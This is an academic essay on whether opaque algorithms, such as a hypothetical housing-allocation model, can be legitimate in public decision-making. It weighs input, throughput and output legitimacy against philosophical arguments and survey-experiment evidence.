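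This is a good defence of throughput as a way of finding faults, but it doesn't answer the charge of double counting. Kröger's remote groups are a problem largely because their members' wishes don't reach Brussels, which is a failure of input. Schmidt and Wood even suggest that debates about where to apply the criteria might replace disputes about justification, which leaves Steffek's main question open.

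A better answer needs an example of a wrong that shows up in neither the vote nor the results. Suppose the housing office mixes up two women's files and refuses them both. It would have refused both on the correct files too, so the same people get flats and the number of nights does not change. The council's vote is also unchanged. But the office decided each woman's case on someone else's file, and each surely has a complaint.

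Steffek could reply that the complaint belongs under output, because Scharpf puts individual rights there. The two sides would then agree that the office wronged the women and disagree only about which kind of legitimacy the wrong falls under. But the council could no longer measure output by nights of homelessness alone, because that figure would leave out the wrong done to the women.

### The rights behind the demand for transparency

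Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, also makes rights central. He argues against Danaher that opaque government loses legitimacy because it leads to violations of obligations and of the public's rights, not because of the opacity itself.

Lotteries suggest that a process can be legitimate even when nobody can trace how it produced its result. A fair housing lottery is no less legitimate because nobody can explain why the drum released number 17. Hidden reasons are more worrying when an official can use them to conceal a bribe, or when they prevent someone from challenging a mistake.

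Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense, so standards developed for human rulers apply to them with less force. He starts from the intuition that rule by algorithm is not legitimate, and concludes that philosophers have to find new grounds for thinking so.

A defender of throughput can reply to the first claim that withholding reasons is itself a violation. Danaher's appeal to moral equality suggests this reply. The Court of Justice's ruling on credit scores fits Volkov better, because the court treated an explanation as a means of contesting the decision. But the housing model is still hard to defend if Volkov is right, because an applicant who can't learn why her eviction lost her 18 nights can't contest that number. His claim is a better defence of systems that put nobody's rights at risk, such as an opaque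 model that times traffic lights.

The second claim has less force in the housing case. Even if the model has no obligations, the council that chose it does, just as a landlord is responsible for fitting a faulty lock. Otherwise, any public body could escape its duties by buying software. Volkov's argument is more troubling for an imagined state where an algorithm oversees government with no human authority above it. Under ends-only control, the council still sets the goal and can switch the system off.

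### How little people understand of ordinary government

In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Chomanski (2022) examines Danaher's argument in light of how little real voters and officials know. On a strict version, a decision that people cannot comprehend has no legitimacy. Chomanski doubts that Danaher fully accepts this, and suggests a weaker version in which a lack of comprehension is a reason to think a decision less legitimate, so the government has to justify using the automated system.

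At first he seems to strengthen Danaher's case. He imagines a town that invites everyone to a public consultation but holds it somewhere reachable only by helicopter. The town can hardly claim to have consulted its residents. An algorithm that anyone could understand after an expensive course has much the same problem. Downs thought voters had little reason to study policy, and most have just as little reason to take the course, especially if they don't expect to encounter a system like pre-trial detention themselves. Poorer people are more likely to be the targets of such systems and less able to afford the training.

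He also thinks it is not enough to tell people what change in their data would have reversed a decision, because checking that claim takes technical skill. He concludes that governments have a presumptive duty not to use algorithms unless the people most likely to be affected can understand the basis of the decisions.

Chomanski then compares algorithms with the officials they would replace. In his example, Queen Oona judges criminal cases, and she is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. A court sage tells her whether each defendant is guilty but never explains why. Independent auditors find that Oona judges more accurately with this advice. With experience she develops a knack that she can't put into words, and her accuracy improves again. Chomanski thinks we should welcome the knack. If Oona could do equally well by deferring to the sage whenever they disagree, he thinks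 we should accept that too. For the same reason, he thinks we should accept an opaque model that is more accurate than officials.

Real judges may resemble Oona. Chomanski cites a review by Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Sporer, which found that the reasons judges give for sentences do not reliably show what influenced them. In one of the studies, judges setting bail said they considered many factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but they followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Chomanski also cites evidence that statistical tools predict more accurately than professionals, even when the professionals can use the tools. He concludes that voters may have little to lose from algorithmic government, because they already live under decisions they don't understand, and that the debate should turn to whether algorithms improve social outcomes.

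Chomanski believes this agrees with Danaher's considered view. Danaher accepts such a trade-off in principle, but he counts opacity as a real loss and calls his conclusion "somewhat pessimistic".

Like the earlier comparison with finance ministries, the argument does defeat the strict requirement, and a defender of throughput has to give it up.

Someone who values process quality can still defend a narrower requirement that concerns the people a decision affects. Voters stay ignorant because learning rarely benefits them, but it can benefit someone who could win an appeal. Suppose a flat would save a refused applicant 90 nights of homelessness. If her vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the policy so that she gets a flat, learning enough to vote well is worth 0.0009 of a night to her. If learning about her own case gives her a 1 in 10 chance of winning an appeal, it is worth 9 nights.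 Voters' general ignorance about housing policy therefore doesn't show that she would lose nothing if she couldn't learn about her own case.

The evidence about judges also helps the defender. It shows that officials can be opaque too, but the researchers found out what the judges were doing and could state it in one sentence, which nobody can do for the way the housing model treats an eviction. A lawyer can object to a judge who simply follows the prosecutor, and a court can change the practice.

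Oona's story is also easier than the housing case because it takes the sage's accuracy as settled, and because a defendant either committed the crime or did not. The housing office can never fully check its model's estimates, and choosing whose nights to count is partly a value judgment.

### Acceptance, accuracy and the right to decide

Another problem with Oona's deference is that nobody made the sage a judge. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that writers on automated decisions often neglect the question of who has the right to decide because they confuse legitimacy with public acceptance or with virtues such as accuracy and fairness.

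Stone and Mittelstadt object to relying on acceptance because people can be wrong about who deserves it. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came to light. Such mistakes are more likely with automated systems, because people stop questioning services they use every day, software seems objective, and companies often keep its workings secret. They still think acceptance is worth studying, partly because the threat of losing it can make organisations behave better, as campaigns against sweatshops did.

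Stone and Mittelstadt use Lazar's three questions, about who decides, how and to what end, to address the confusion of legitimacy with accuracy and fairness. An excellent investor would manage a wasteful friend's finances better than the friend does, but still has no right to take them over. Similarly, they argue, a company does not gain the right to decide because its model is accurate, fair and efficient. They also treat transparency and opportunities to contest a decision as part of how power is used. On their account, most of what Schmidt calls throughput therefore cannot give anyone the right to decide. Failures of throughput can remove that right, for example when an authority that may use a power only fairly uses it unfairly.

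The warning rules out the second part of the view that choosing the goals and judging the results is enough. A 20% fall in homelessness may be a good reason to keep the model, but it gives nobody the authority to run it. The first part has more support, because Stone and Mittelstadt think democratic authorisation is the most promising way to make automated decisions legitimate. They compare it with insurance. Legislatures and regulators decide who may sell insurance, how much capital insurers must hold and what discrimination is illegal, and then leave insurers to set each premium. A council could likewise leave technical decisions to experts, but it would first have to decide who may make them and within what limits, and a vote to minimise nights of homelessness doesn't settle that.

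This criticism applies most strongly to the view that institutions can supply what the algorithm lacks. Audits, human review and letters giving reasons all improve how the city uses its power, but an office with no authority to allocate flats would not gain it by adding an appeal panel. The criticism applies only partly to Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, because one of their six threats is that elected representatives lose control. But their remedies for bias and wasted money don't settle who should decide. Abiri works with perceived legitimacy, so the warning about acceptance applies to him directly, although his worry about "legitimacy-washing" shows that he sees the danger.

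The view that no vote can cure opacity mostly avoids both confusions. Danaher agrees that accuracy is not enough, and he does not appeal to what people happen to accept. Stone and Mittelstadt praise *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* for clearly distinguishing legitimacy from belief in it. But their own distinction between having authority and using it well raises a difficulty for Danaher. If comprehension concerns only how power is used, a model's opacity may be evidence that the council is using its authority badly, but not that it lacks authority.

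A defender of throughput can answer that the question of who may decide already involves the process. Stone and Mittelstadt's own account of democratic authorisation requires voters with enough information to judge what candidates propose, and elections and appeals through which people can contest decisions. Those requirements overlap heavily with transparency and accountability. Lazar's example of the litter constables supports a similar point, since a town that keeps no record of whom it chose has failed to authorise anyone.

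This answer works for the rules and limits that residents need to know for their authorisation to mean anything, but it does less for the refused applicant. If the council orders the model to ignore psychiatric records, an auditor can look for breaches without knowing why she lost 18 nights because of an eviction. But suppose the council allows the model to count an eviction only as far as it truly affects a person's prospects. Nobody can then tell whether the model kept to that limit in her case without knowing whether 18 was the right number.

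## Whether good results can make up for an opaque process

Suppose the council admits that it cannot justify the 18 nights and that this is a real failing. It can still argue that the 20% fall in homelessness outweighs the failing. This argument relies on compensation, meaning that a surplus of one kind of legitimacy can make up for a shortage of another. If the argument is right, the council can keep the model without pretending that anyone understands it. If good results can never make up for an opaque process, even a 50% fall would not be enough.

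### How Schmidt thinks the three kinds interact

In her 2010 working paper, Schmidt argued that more of one kind of legitimacy need not mean less of another, and that suitable reforms could make all three reinforce each other in a "virtuous circle".

Schmidt is less optimistic in her 2013 article. She says that input and output can make up for each other, so a policy that works well may compensate for low participation, and wide participation for a mediocre policy. Better throughput cannot make up for a bad policy or a lack of participation, but bad throughput can discredit both input and output. By bad throughput she means governing that is oppressive, incompetent, corrupt or biased. She thinks it regularly damages the European Union's legitimacy in the public's eyes, "regardless of how extensive the input or effective the output".

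Schmidt uses "trade-off" in two senses. Sometimes she means that more of one kind of legitimacy makes up for less of another, which is compensation. Elsewhere she means that more of one kind causes less of another, as when party politics makes an expert regulator less effective. Both senses apply to the housing council, which gave up a process it could explain in order to get better results and now argues that those results make up for the loss.

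Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that even the best procedure cannot compensate for bad policy or minimal participation, and warns officials against assuming that it can. But she also calls throughput indispensable, particularly where voters are far removed from the decision and where it takes time to tell whether a policy has worked.

Schmidt's examples of bad procedure are mostly scandals. Richard Nixon expanded environmental and social policy and opened relations with China, but the cover-up of the Watergate burglary cast doubt on his whole record. The European Commission under Jacques Santer resigned in 1999 over nepotism and improper contracts, one of which paid a commissioner's dentist for research on HIV. The scandal drew attention away from the Commission's work on the euro and on admitting new member states, and it strengthened critics'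 complaints about the democratic deficit. She also thinks that Tony Blair lost more legitimacy by obscuring how weak the evidence for Iraqi weapons was than by deciding to invade, although the two effects are hard to separate because the war went so badly.

In all these cases somebody misbehaved or hid something. A council that openly says nobody can explain its model has done neither, so Schmidt's claim about bad procedure may not apply to it. She thinks people hardly notice improvements in throughput, so if an explanation is merely something a better process would offer, her theory predicts that its absence will have little effect on public opinion. But she also says that violating transparency or accountability can do serious damage. If residents see the missing explanation as a violation, her theory predicts harm that good results will not repair.

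In a passage more encouraging for the council, Schmidt (2013) observes that people accept independent national regulators because elected politicians created them and can change their decisions. This input balances a process that is closed to everyday politics. The council's power to change the goal or switch the model off might work similarly, although the council cannot ask the model for reasons as it could ask a regulator.

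Other research supports the idea that the three kinds of legitimacy affect one another. Caby and Frehen report that nearly all the relevant studies in their review found such effects. In a case study of talks between employers and players' unions in European professional football, a decline in throughput legitimacy weakened both input and output legitimacy. A survey of people involved in 166 Dutch water projects linked better throughput legitimacy to better results. That finding is compatible with Schmidt's view, because a good process can help produce a good policy even if it cannot make up for a bad policy.

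Doberstein and Millar (2014), in *Balancing a House of Cards*, studied the networks that govern homelessness policy in Toronto and Calgary. They argue that a network can exchange input legitimacy for output legitimacy, but needs throughput legitimacy to stay legitimate over time. They find that throughput amplifies what happens elsewhere, starting a virtuous cycle when the process is good and a vicious one when it is bad. Their account gives good process a larger role than Schmidt's 2013 article does. The study is only indirect evidence about the housing model, because the members of a network can question one another.

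### The euro crisis

Schmidt applies her scheme to the euro area debt crisis that began in 2010. As the Greek government's finances collapsed, investors began to doubt other southern European countries. The member states set up a temporary rescue fund over a weekend in May 2010 and later agreed on a permanent one.

Schmidt sees this decision as a gain in input legitimacy at the European level, because the leaders who made it represented their national electorates. The process was poor, because the German chancellor Angela Merkel delayed while the crisis got worse. The output was good because the leaders saved the euro. But Greece, Ireland and Portugal had to adopt austerity budgets in return for help, and their governments gave up economic autonomy to experts from the Union and the International Monetary Fund. Schmidt describes this as trading national input for output. In 2011 she thought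 much of the public in these countries accepted the trade for the moment, despite protests, because people believed austerity would work.

European leaders then tried to build trust through procedure, with numerical budget targets, automatic mechanisms and expert oversight. Schmidt argued that this was no substitute for continuing debate about economic policy that included parliaments. Having every government follow the rules would not help legitimacy if austerity turned out to be "the wrong kind of medicine".

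By the time of Schmidt's 2019 chapter, bad economic results had led the European Commission and the European Central Bank to interpret the rules more flexibly, though they kept quiet about it or denied it. Economic performance improved, but the secrecy damaged trust. Schmidt thinks it may even have kept officials from getting credit for the improvement. They seemed to be sticking to rules that did not work, and they looked less responsive to voters than they were. Perceptions of the process improved after the next Commission, under Jean-Claude Juncker, began to admit the flexibility and set out rules for it.

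This part of the case most resembles the housing model, because results improved while the public could not see how. It is evidence against the idea that good results can make up for an opaque process, since the public lost trust despite the improvement. However, the officials also misled people, so the case does not show what would have happened if the process had been opaque but the officials had been honest.

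The case also partly supports people who put results first. Officials feared that announcing the change would lead to legal challenges or break up political deals, so an open process might have prevented the improvement. The permanent rescue fund similarly argues that publishing the reasons for its investment decisions would benefit the markets at the expense of the country it was trying to help. For Schmidt, much depends on whether secrecy prevents something worse or hides a problematic decision. The housing council does fairly well on this test, because it accepted opacity to reduce homelessness and is not hiding anything it knows. But unlike the rescue fund, which could publish its reasons once the danger had passed, the council will never have the model's reasons to publish.

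### Three ways of combining the scores

Schmidt does not say how much legitimacy a bad process takes away, or whether good enough results could restore it. Rough numbers can help separate the possible answers.

Let *I*, *T* and *O* be scores for input, throughput and output, each from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as possible). The model can be compared with a human office in which caseworkers use a published points system. Suppose that without any flats the 10,000 applicants would spend 1,000,000 nights homeless over the year. The model's choice of tenants prevents 200,000 of those nights and the caseworkers' choice would prevent 120,000, so the model gets 0.9 for output and the office 0.5. On throughput the model gets 0.2 and the office 0.6, because the office's staff can tell applicants how they scored. The model does slightly better on input, 0.7 against 0.6, because the councillors could compare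 forecasts for several goals before they voted.

| | *I* | *T* | *O* | Average | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.126 |
| Human office | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0.180 |

The algorithm has a higher average score, (*I* + *T* + *O*) / 3, than the office, at 0.60 to 0.57. In an average, a gain of 0.1 on output offsets a loss of 0.1 on throughput, however low throughput already is. High input and output scores can therefore make up for low throughput, limited only by the top of the scale. A system with no throughput legitimacy would also score 0.60 if it had 0.9 on both input and output. The result also depends heavily on the weights. If throughput counts double, the algorithm falls to 0.50 and the office scores 0.58.

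A minimum threshold of 0.4 on each score rules out the algorithm, whose throughput is 0.2, but not the office. This rule is based on the assumption that each kind of legitimacy protects something people should not have to give up in exchange for the others. The choice of threshold is hard to justify. A threshold of 0.2 lets both systems pass without showing which is better. If the threshold is 0.55, the algorithm fails on throughput and the office fails on output, but the city still has to allocate the flats.

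The office scores higher on the product, *I* × *T* × *O*, with 0.18 against the algorithm's 0.126. Multiplying the scores makes the value of each kind of legitimacy depend on the others, so good results are worth less when the process is bad. Better results can still compensate for a worse process, but they have to be much better. Here, even perfect results would raise the algorithm only to 0.14, which is still below the office. Raising its throughput from 0.2 to 0.3 would take it to 0.189, above the office. Under this rule, the council should fund audits and appeals before it tries to improve the predictions.

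None of these rules quite matches Schmidt's view, because she does not treat the three kinds alike. A closer rule would average input and output, and reduce the result only if throughput fell below an adequate level. If that level were 0.5, the algorithm's throughput of 0.2 would be 40% of it, so its average would shrink from 0.80 to 0.32. The office would keep its average of 0.55. Throughput above 0.5 would add nothing, which fits her claim that the public hardly notices extra throughput. Doberstein and Millar also suggest a mixture, since a necessary condition works like a threshold and an amplifier works like multiplication.

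The numbers are only an aid to thought, because legitimacy has no unit and researchers do not agree on how to measure even one of its three kinds. Only eight of the 23 publications that Caby and Frehen chose to read in full measured the level of throughput, using between two and twelve indicators. Most indicators were yes-or-no questions, and some conflicted. One researcher might credit a process for following a fixed mandate, while another might credit it for letting participants change the mandate. Two careful assessors could easily give the housing model 0.2 and 0.3 for throughput, and under the product rule they would disagree about which system was better. A single score also hides that the model is excellent on efficacy and poor on transparency.

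Still, anyone who says that good results make up for opacity relies on something like one of these rules. Whether the average is the right rule depends on whether good results keep their full value when the process is opaque. Four arguments suggest that they don't, or that their value doesn't go where it is needed.

### Knowing that the results are good

Good results can't justify a system to people who have no way of knowing that the results are good. Suppose the city measures homelessness from shelter records, which show a fall from 1,000,000 nights to 800,000 in a year. But the shelters tightened their entry rules that year, and nights that people spent in cars or on friends' sofas rose from 300,000 to 480,000, so the total fell by only about 1.5%, from 1,300,000 to 1,280,000. An office that runs both the model and the count has little incentive to discover this.

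The problem is worse at the start, because the council refuses the first 9,000 applicants before the model has produced any results in the city. The council can offer only a forecast, so it is asking people to accept an opaque process in exchange for a benefit that may not arrive. Schmidt thinks throughput matters most in situations like this.

Someone who puts results first can reply that this is an argument for a trustworthy count, and that a count can be trustworthy even if nobody understands the model. An independent statistics office could interview a sample of applicants about where they slept, and the city could test the model against its caseworkers before adopting it.

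The reply largely succeeds, but it still requires more than good results. The people who count the nights must be independent, publish their methods and answer criticism, and these are throughput standards. If nobody meets them, the council's output score of 0.9 is only a claim that residents cannot check. This supports the product rule's assumption that output loses value as throughput falls, but only for the part of throughput that concerns measurement. An opaque model with an honest and competent evaluator would still pass.

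### Results that the voters would reject

A system can also reach the goal people voted for in a way they would not have accepted. Schmidt cites a related argument by the political theorist Furio Cerutti that performance is not enough for legitimacy unless it serves values people hold. She mentions European Court of Justice rulings that promoted free movement between member states. Some restricted trade unions' right to strike, and another struck down Austrian medical schools' quotas for German students. One could see these rulings as good for Europeans as a whole, but many people saw them as an attack on their national labour relations and welfare systems.

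The housing model might do something similar without anyone noticing. Suppose a man who did not get a flat would spend 40 nights homeless in the city, then leave for another town and sleep rough there for 160 more. The city's records of similar people stop when they leave, so the model estimates that a flat would save only 40 nights of homelessness for someone like him. It gives the flat to someone who would have been homeless in the city for 100 nights. Homelessness in the city falls, and an honest evaluator who counts only the city's nights confirms it. Yet part of the fall comes from passing over people who were likely to be homeless somewhere else, which few residents would have voted for.

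Someone who puts results first can reply that the council should have set a better goal. It can vote to count nights anywhere in the country and pay for the research to track them. Human officials also meet targets in ways that defeat their purpose, sometimes deliberately, and a caseworker might well pass over applicants with relatives elsewhere. Politicians often learn what they want only after seeing the results of what they asked for, so some mistakes of this kind are a normal part of setting goals.

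The council can correct the goal, but only after someone has found the problem. Under a points system, a tenants' group could read a rule about relatives in other towns and object before anyone lost a flat. With the model, someone first has to suspect that people are leaving and then find them. Until then, the output score of 0.9 is too high. Part of the surplus meant to make up for the opacity does not exist, and nobody knows this, partly because the model is opaque.

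### When the results get worse

If the council justifies the model by its results, that justification weakens when the results get worse. In the worked example, the algorithm's average score stays above the office's only while its output score is above 0.8, assuming that the office's scores do not change. A model trained on old records could easily fall below that if rents rose or a large employer closed. Where people trust the process, applicants might accept a bad year because they think the office has treated them fairly, but a city that relies on good totals lacks that support. This is consistent with Doberstein and Millar's claim that throughput sustains legitimacy over time.

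People who put results first can accept the description and deny that it is a problem, because we want support for a public system to fall when it stops working. If a housing office failed for ten years but kept everyone's support because its letters were clear and its staff polite, homeless people would be worse off than if it had lost that support after two. The argument also has to compare the algorithm with the human office, whose results would probably suffer in a recession too. If output fell by 0.2 for both systems, the algorithm would still have the higher average, 0.53 to 0.50.

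This is a fairly weak argument about what makes a system right. A surgeon's claim to operate depends on continuing skill, but nobody thinks that makes the claim worthless while the skill lasts.

Opacity is a stronger objection when results are bad, because it limits what a council can do about them. Austerity programmes in the euro crisis kept some support while they caused hardship, because people had been given a theory of why the hardship would end, and economists could dispute that theory. Suppose a council uses an opaque model to reduce homelessness, and nights of homelessness rise by 15% in the third year. Nobody can say what the model is getting wrong or why the fourth year should be better. The council can retrain the model without knowing whether that will help, or return to caseworkers if it still employs any. The system can therefore lose public support quickly, and the council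 has little it can do to win that support back.

### The person who was refused

The arguments so far are about whether the good results are real, wanted or lasting. Even if they are all three, the refused applicant can still say that they do not answer her complaint, because the benefit went to other people. When a railway company takes someone's garden, it pays her rather than telling her that passengers' shorter journeys have made up for the loss. The council has prevented 200,000 nights of homelessness, but it did not help this applicant and still has not told her why it refused her.

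The reply begins with the people who would be worse off under the alternative. Suppose the model and the caseworkers would choose 600 of the same tenants. If the city went back to having caseworkers decide, 400 flats would go to people for whom a flat prevents an average of 50 nights of homelessness, instead of people for whom it prevents 250. That would add 80,000 nights of homelessness a year, equivalent to 219 more people without a home every night. Each of the 400 who lost out would get a letter explaining their points, but few of them would probably think the letter was worth 250 nights without a home. They are easy to overlook because, unlike the refused applicant, they don't know that they are the ones who would lose out.

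A defender of the model can also justify it to the applicant herself. Before the allocation, an applicant who knew nothing about her own chances would expect the model to save her 20 nights (200,000 divided among 10,000 applicants) and the office to save her 12. The model therefore gave her better prospects too, even though she lost.

But applicants do know something about themselves. A woman with an eviction on her record might expect to gain 5 nights from the model and 10 from the points system, which would make the model the worse choice for her from the start. She can work out her chances under the points system by reading it. To learn her chances under the model, she needs someone to have published results for people like her, and few people may be like her in all the ways that affect its decisions. The justification works for applicants on average, and her complaint was about being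 given that kind of answer.

She can also say that she is asking for a reason for the decision, not for a flat, and that people can have a right to a reason without a right to a flat. On this view, the 400 who lose their flats under the human office suffer a misfortune, because there are too few flats, whereas the council wrongs the applicant by deciding her case without a reason it can give her. That distinction explains why good totals cannot remove her complaint, but it does not show that the council must always avoid such a wrong, however much others lose. The 400 could fairly reply that the city chose a method it knew to be worse, so their extra nights on the street result from policy as well as bad luck.

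So the council still owes her an answer when the results are good, but good results can sometimes justify not giving her one. Whether they do depends mostly on how much the city would lose by using a process it could explain. A loss of 80,000 nights is a serious reason to leave her without an answer. But if a readable points system came within 1,000 nights of the model, the opaque version would save only one extra night per flat, and the council would struggle to tell her that this was worth it.

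## What survey experiments show about citizens' trade-offs

Survey experiments measure only perceived legitimacy. They can show whether residents would accept the housing model, but not whether the council owes the refused applicant a reason, since people can be wrong about who deserves their acceptance. They can also provide evidence about Schmidt's claims that a bad process discredits good results in the public's eyes and that people hardly notice improvements to an adequate process.

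In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a description and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, any large difference in the average answers probably comes from the description. The method's weakness is that people are reacting to a few lines of text, usually about a decision that does not affect them.

### An algorithm for the European Union's budget

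Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, ran the experiment that most closely follows the three kinds of legitimacy. In April 2019 they invited 3,000 members of a German volunteer panel to take part and analysed the answers of 572. The sample was not representative of Germany. About 59% of participants had a tertiary education, and panel members take part without pay, mostly because a topic interests them.

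All respondents read about 250 words on how the European Union (EU) distributes its annual budget and saw the same pie chart of spending. Only the closing paragraph differed. In one version, politicians in the EU institutions decided on the budget, as they do now. In another, an algorithm decided alone. In the hybrid version, the algorithm suggested a budget and the politicians passed it.

Participants then rated a series of statements from 1 (do not agree) to 5 (agree). The input statements covered whether all citizens had the opportunity to participate, and whether people like the participant could voice their opinions and influence the process. For throughput, participants rated how fair, satisfactory and appropriate the process was. For output, they rated whether the process could achieve four goals, such as protecting the environment and making the European economy more competitive.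 A second output measure covered whether they accepted the decision, agreed with it and found it satisfying.

The algorithm alone did worse than the politicians on every measure. It scored 0.494 lower on input, 0.346 lower on throughput and 0.347 lower on approval of the decision. It averaged 3.15 for achieving the goals, compared with 3.37 for the politicians. The hybrid did clearly worse than the politicians only on input, by 0.262. The politicians scored just 1.90 out of 5 on input, so participants thought that giving an algorithm the budget would weaken a process in which they already felt they had little say.

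Starke and Lünich had expected participants to rate the algorithm above politicians on output legitimacy, partly because earlier surveys had found Europeans fairly positive about AI. Participants rated it lower, even though the budget was identical in all three versions. People's opinion of a result evidently depends in part on who produced it, so good results may not win the public over to an unpopular process. But the participants had no evidence that the algorithm's budget worked any better, and people might respond differently if a city could show, for example, a 20% fall in homelessness.

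The experiment also provides little evidence about ends-only control, because participants were not told who had set the algorithm's goals. They read only that it would use all available data to deliver optimal results. Some might have assumed that engineers had decided what "optimal" meant. If so, the low input score could reflect the lack of a vote on the goals as much as the loss of control over the means. The gap might have been smaller if participants had read that the European Parliament had debated and voted on the goals. Some participants may also have assumed that politicians were involved. Those who read about the algorithm alone rated the size of politicians' role at 2.63 out of 5 on average.

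The throughput score has a similar problem, because none of its three statements mentioned transparency, accountability or openness. Participants might have found the process unfair because it was secret, because it neglected poor regions or because a machine ran it. The 0.346 drop therefore shows that people liked the process less, but not that opacity was the reason. The statements also resemble those about the decision, since participants rated whether the process and the decision were satisfactory. This may be why the two scores fell by almost the same amount.

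### The price of transparency

People asked how much they value transparency may not know, or may give the answer that sounds responsible. Conjoint experiments, which come from market research, avoid this by asking people to choose between packages of features. For example, a shopper might choose between a light, expensive laptop and a heavy, cheap one. After enough choices, researchers can estimate how much more the average shopper would pay for a laptop that is one kilogram lighter.

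König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*, used this method in two German studies with more than 3,000 participants in total. The samples matched the population in age, gender and region. One study was about an algorithm that predicts burglaries, so that the police can watch the right areas more closely. Each participant made ten choices, each time between two versions of the algorithm and having no algorithm at all. The versions differed in four features:

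- **Detection rate:** the algorithm predicted 5, 10 or 15 of every 100 burglaries.
- **Transparency:** only the software company knew how the algorithm worked, the police also understood its general logic, or independent experts tested it thoroughly.
- **Stakeholder involvement:** the developers involved nobody, asked stakeholders for their opinions, or asked for their consent.
- **Cost:** each household paid €6, €12 or €18 a year.

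König and colleagues treat the detection rate as output, transparency as throughput and stakeholder involvement as input. They use a statistical model to estimate each feature's utility, a measure of how strongly it attracts people to a package. One extra percentage point of detection added about 0.15 to a package's utility. Letting the police understand the algorithm's general logic added roughly 0.68, as much as 4.5 extra percentage points of detection.

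In this kind of model, if one package has a utility *d* higher than another, people choose it *e*^*d* times as often. If two burglary algorithms differed only in transparency, about twice as many people would choose the transparent one, because its utility is 0.68 higher and *e*^0.68 is about 2. Suppose instead that the opaque algorithm predicts 10% of burglaries and the transparent one 5%. The opaque one gains 0.75 for detection and loses 0.68 for transparency, so about 52% of people would choose it. If it predicts 15%, about 70% would.

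Participants were also willing to accept an algorithm for its results alone. On average, they preferred an opaque algorithm with no stakeholder involvement, the lowest cost and a 10% detection rate over no algorithm. Telling half of them that a human expert predicted only 2.1% of burglaries did not noticeably change their choices.

In the other study, 2,661 participants considered either the burglary algorithm or one that predicts skin cancer. Half of each group saw detection rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, and the other half saw 85%, 90% and 95%. People who saw the low rates would give up about 4 percentage points of detection for transparency, and people who saw the high rates would give up more than 6. An extra point evidently mattered less to people when the algorithm already found most cases.

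König and colleagues conclude that people will trade away transparency and stakeholder involvement for small gains in effectiveness, and that citizens therefore seem unlikely to demand accountable algorithms. But whether these gains are small is debatable. If a burglary prediction algorithm's detection rate rises from 5% to 9.5%, it predicts nearly twice as many burglaries. If a skin cancer algorithm improves from 85% to 91%, it misses 9 out of 100 cases instead of 15, which is 40% fewer. Someone could care a lot about transparency and still give it up for gains of this size.

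The claim that effectiveness matters most also depends on the range of detection rates that participants saw. The full ten-point range was worth about 1.5 in utility, more than twice as much as transparency. If the rates had run only from 5% to 8%, the best rate would have added 0.45, and transparency would have looked more important. The estimate that transparency is worth 4.5 percentage points of detection is therefore more informative than the ranking, although people might also value a point differently if they saw a different range.

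Participants did not seem to care what sort of transparency they got. They valued thorough tests by independent experts no more than the police understanding the system's general logic, and they valued asking stakeholders for consent no more than asking for their opinions. Yet an auditor who can examine the whole system is a much better safeguard than a police department that roughly understands it. This fits Schmidt's view that the public gives little credit for such improvements. The result is worrying for a council that pays for good audits in the hope of public support.

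None of these features would give the refused applicant what she asked for. Police who know how an algorithm works in general may still be unable to tell residents why there are more patrols in their street. The predictions also have fairly mild consequences, because they lead to extra patrols or screening and no one is refused a home. König and colleagues acknowledge that people may care more about transparency when an algorithm has harmed them. Research on procedural justice also suggests that people demand a fair process most when they dislike the outcome.

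### Whether results change how much the process matters

Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski tested compensation more directly in *Why it's not just about the outcome*, though their conjoint experiment did not involve algorithms. They surveyed 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Participants imagined that their region was building a new underground line and chose between commissions to plan it. Each commission consisted of either directly elected members, independent experts or delegates from local governments. It made public either all its documents and negotiations or only its final decisions. The commissions also differed in how far they exceeded their budgets.

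People cared most about the budget. They were almost 20 percentage points more likely to choose a commission that overspent by 0–10% than one that overspent by 20–30%. But they also preferred elected members and open negotiations.

John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argue in *Stealth Democracy* that most citizens care about procedures only when things go wrong. If so, elected members and open negotiations should matter more when a commission overspends badly. Strebel and colleagues tested this in an experiment and found no sign of it. Their article, *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance*, reports that the effects of input and throughput were largely independent of output.

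This is some of the best evidence on how people combine the three kinds of legitimacy. If the effect of a good process on perceived legitimacy doesn't depend much on the results, then the effect of good results doesn't depend much on the process either. Perceived legitimacy would then be closer to an average of the scores for each kind than to their product, and a large enough success could make up for closed negotiations. This counts against Schmidt's claim that bad throughput spoils good output, although publishing only the decisions is much milder than the corruption and oppression she has in mind.

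The choice of members mattered somewhat more when a commission could carry out its decisions without the approval of local authorities, but transparency did not become more important. The housing model's decisions take effect without anyone's approval, so residents might care particularly about who controls it. But they might also react quite differently to a model than to a commission, since a commissioner, unlike the model, can explain why a station is in the wrong place.

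Voters can also trade away democratic procedures in more familiar settings. In *Do voters support democracy at all costs?*, Werner and Snagovsky presented people in Australia and the United Kingdom with potential political leaders. Participants valued both democratic norms and policies they agreed with, but were willing to give up some democracy to get those policies. The council should therefore not assume that residents who say they believe in democracy would choose a fair process over a successful one.

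### Permits, appeals and hearings

Permit decisions are closer to the housing case, because officials apply a rule to one person's application and can refuse it. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveyed 2,143 people in the United Kingdom in December 2019. Participants chose between systems for processing work visas and then between systems for residents' parking permits. All the systems used AI but differed in accuracy (80%, 90% or 99% of decisions correct), cost, the computer's share of each decision (25% to 100%), whether applicants could appeal, and whether information about how the algorithm worked was available. Visa systems also differed in who had developed the algorithm, and parking systems in whether officials shared applicants' personal data with other departments.

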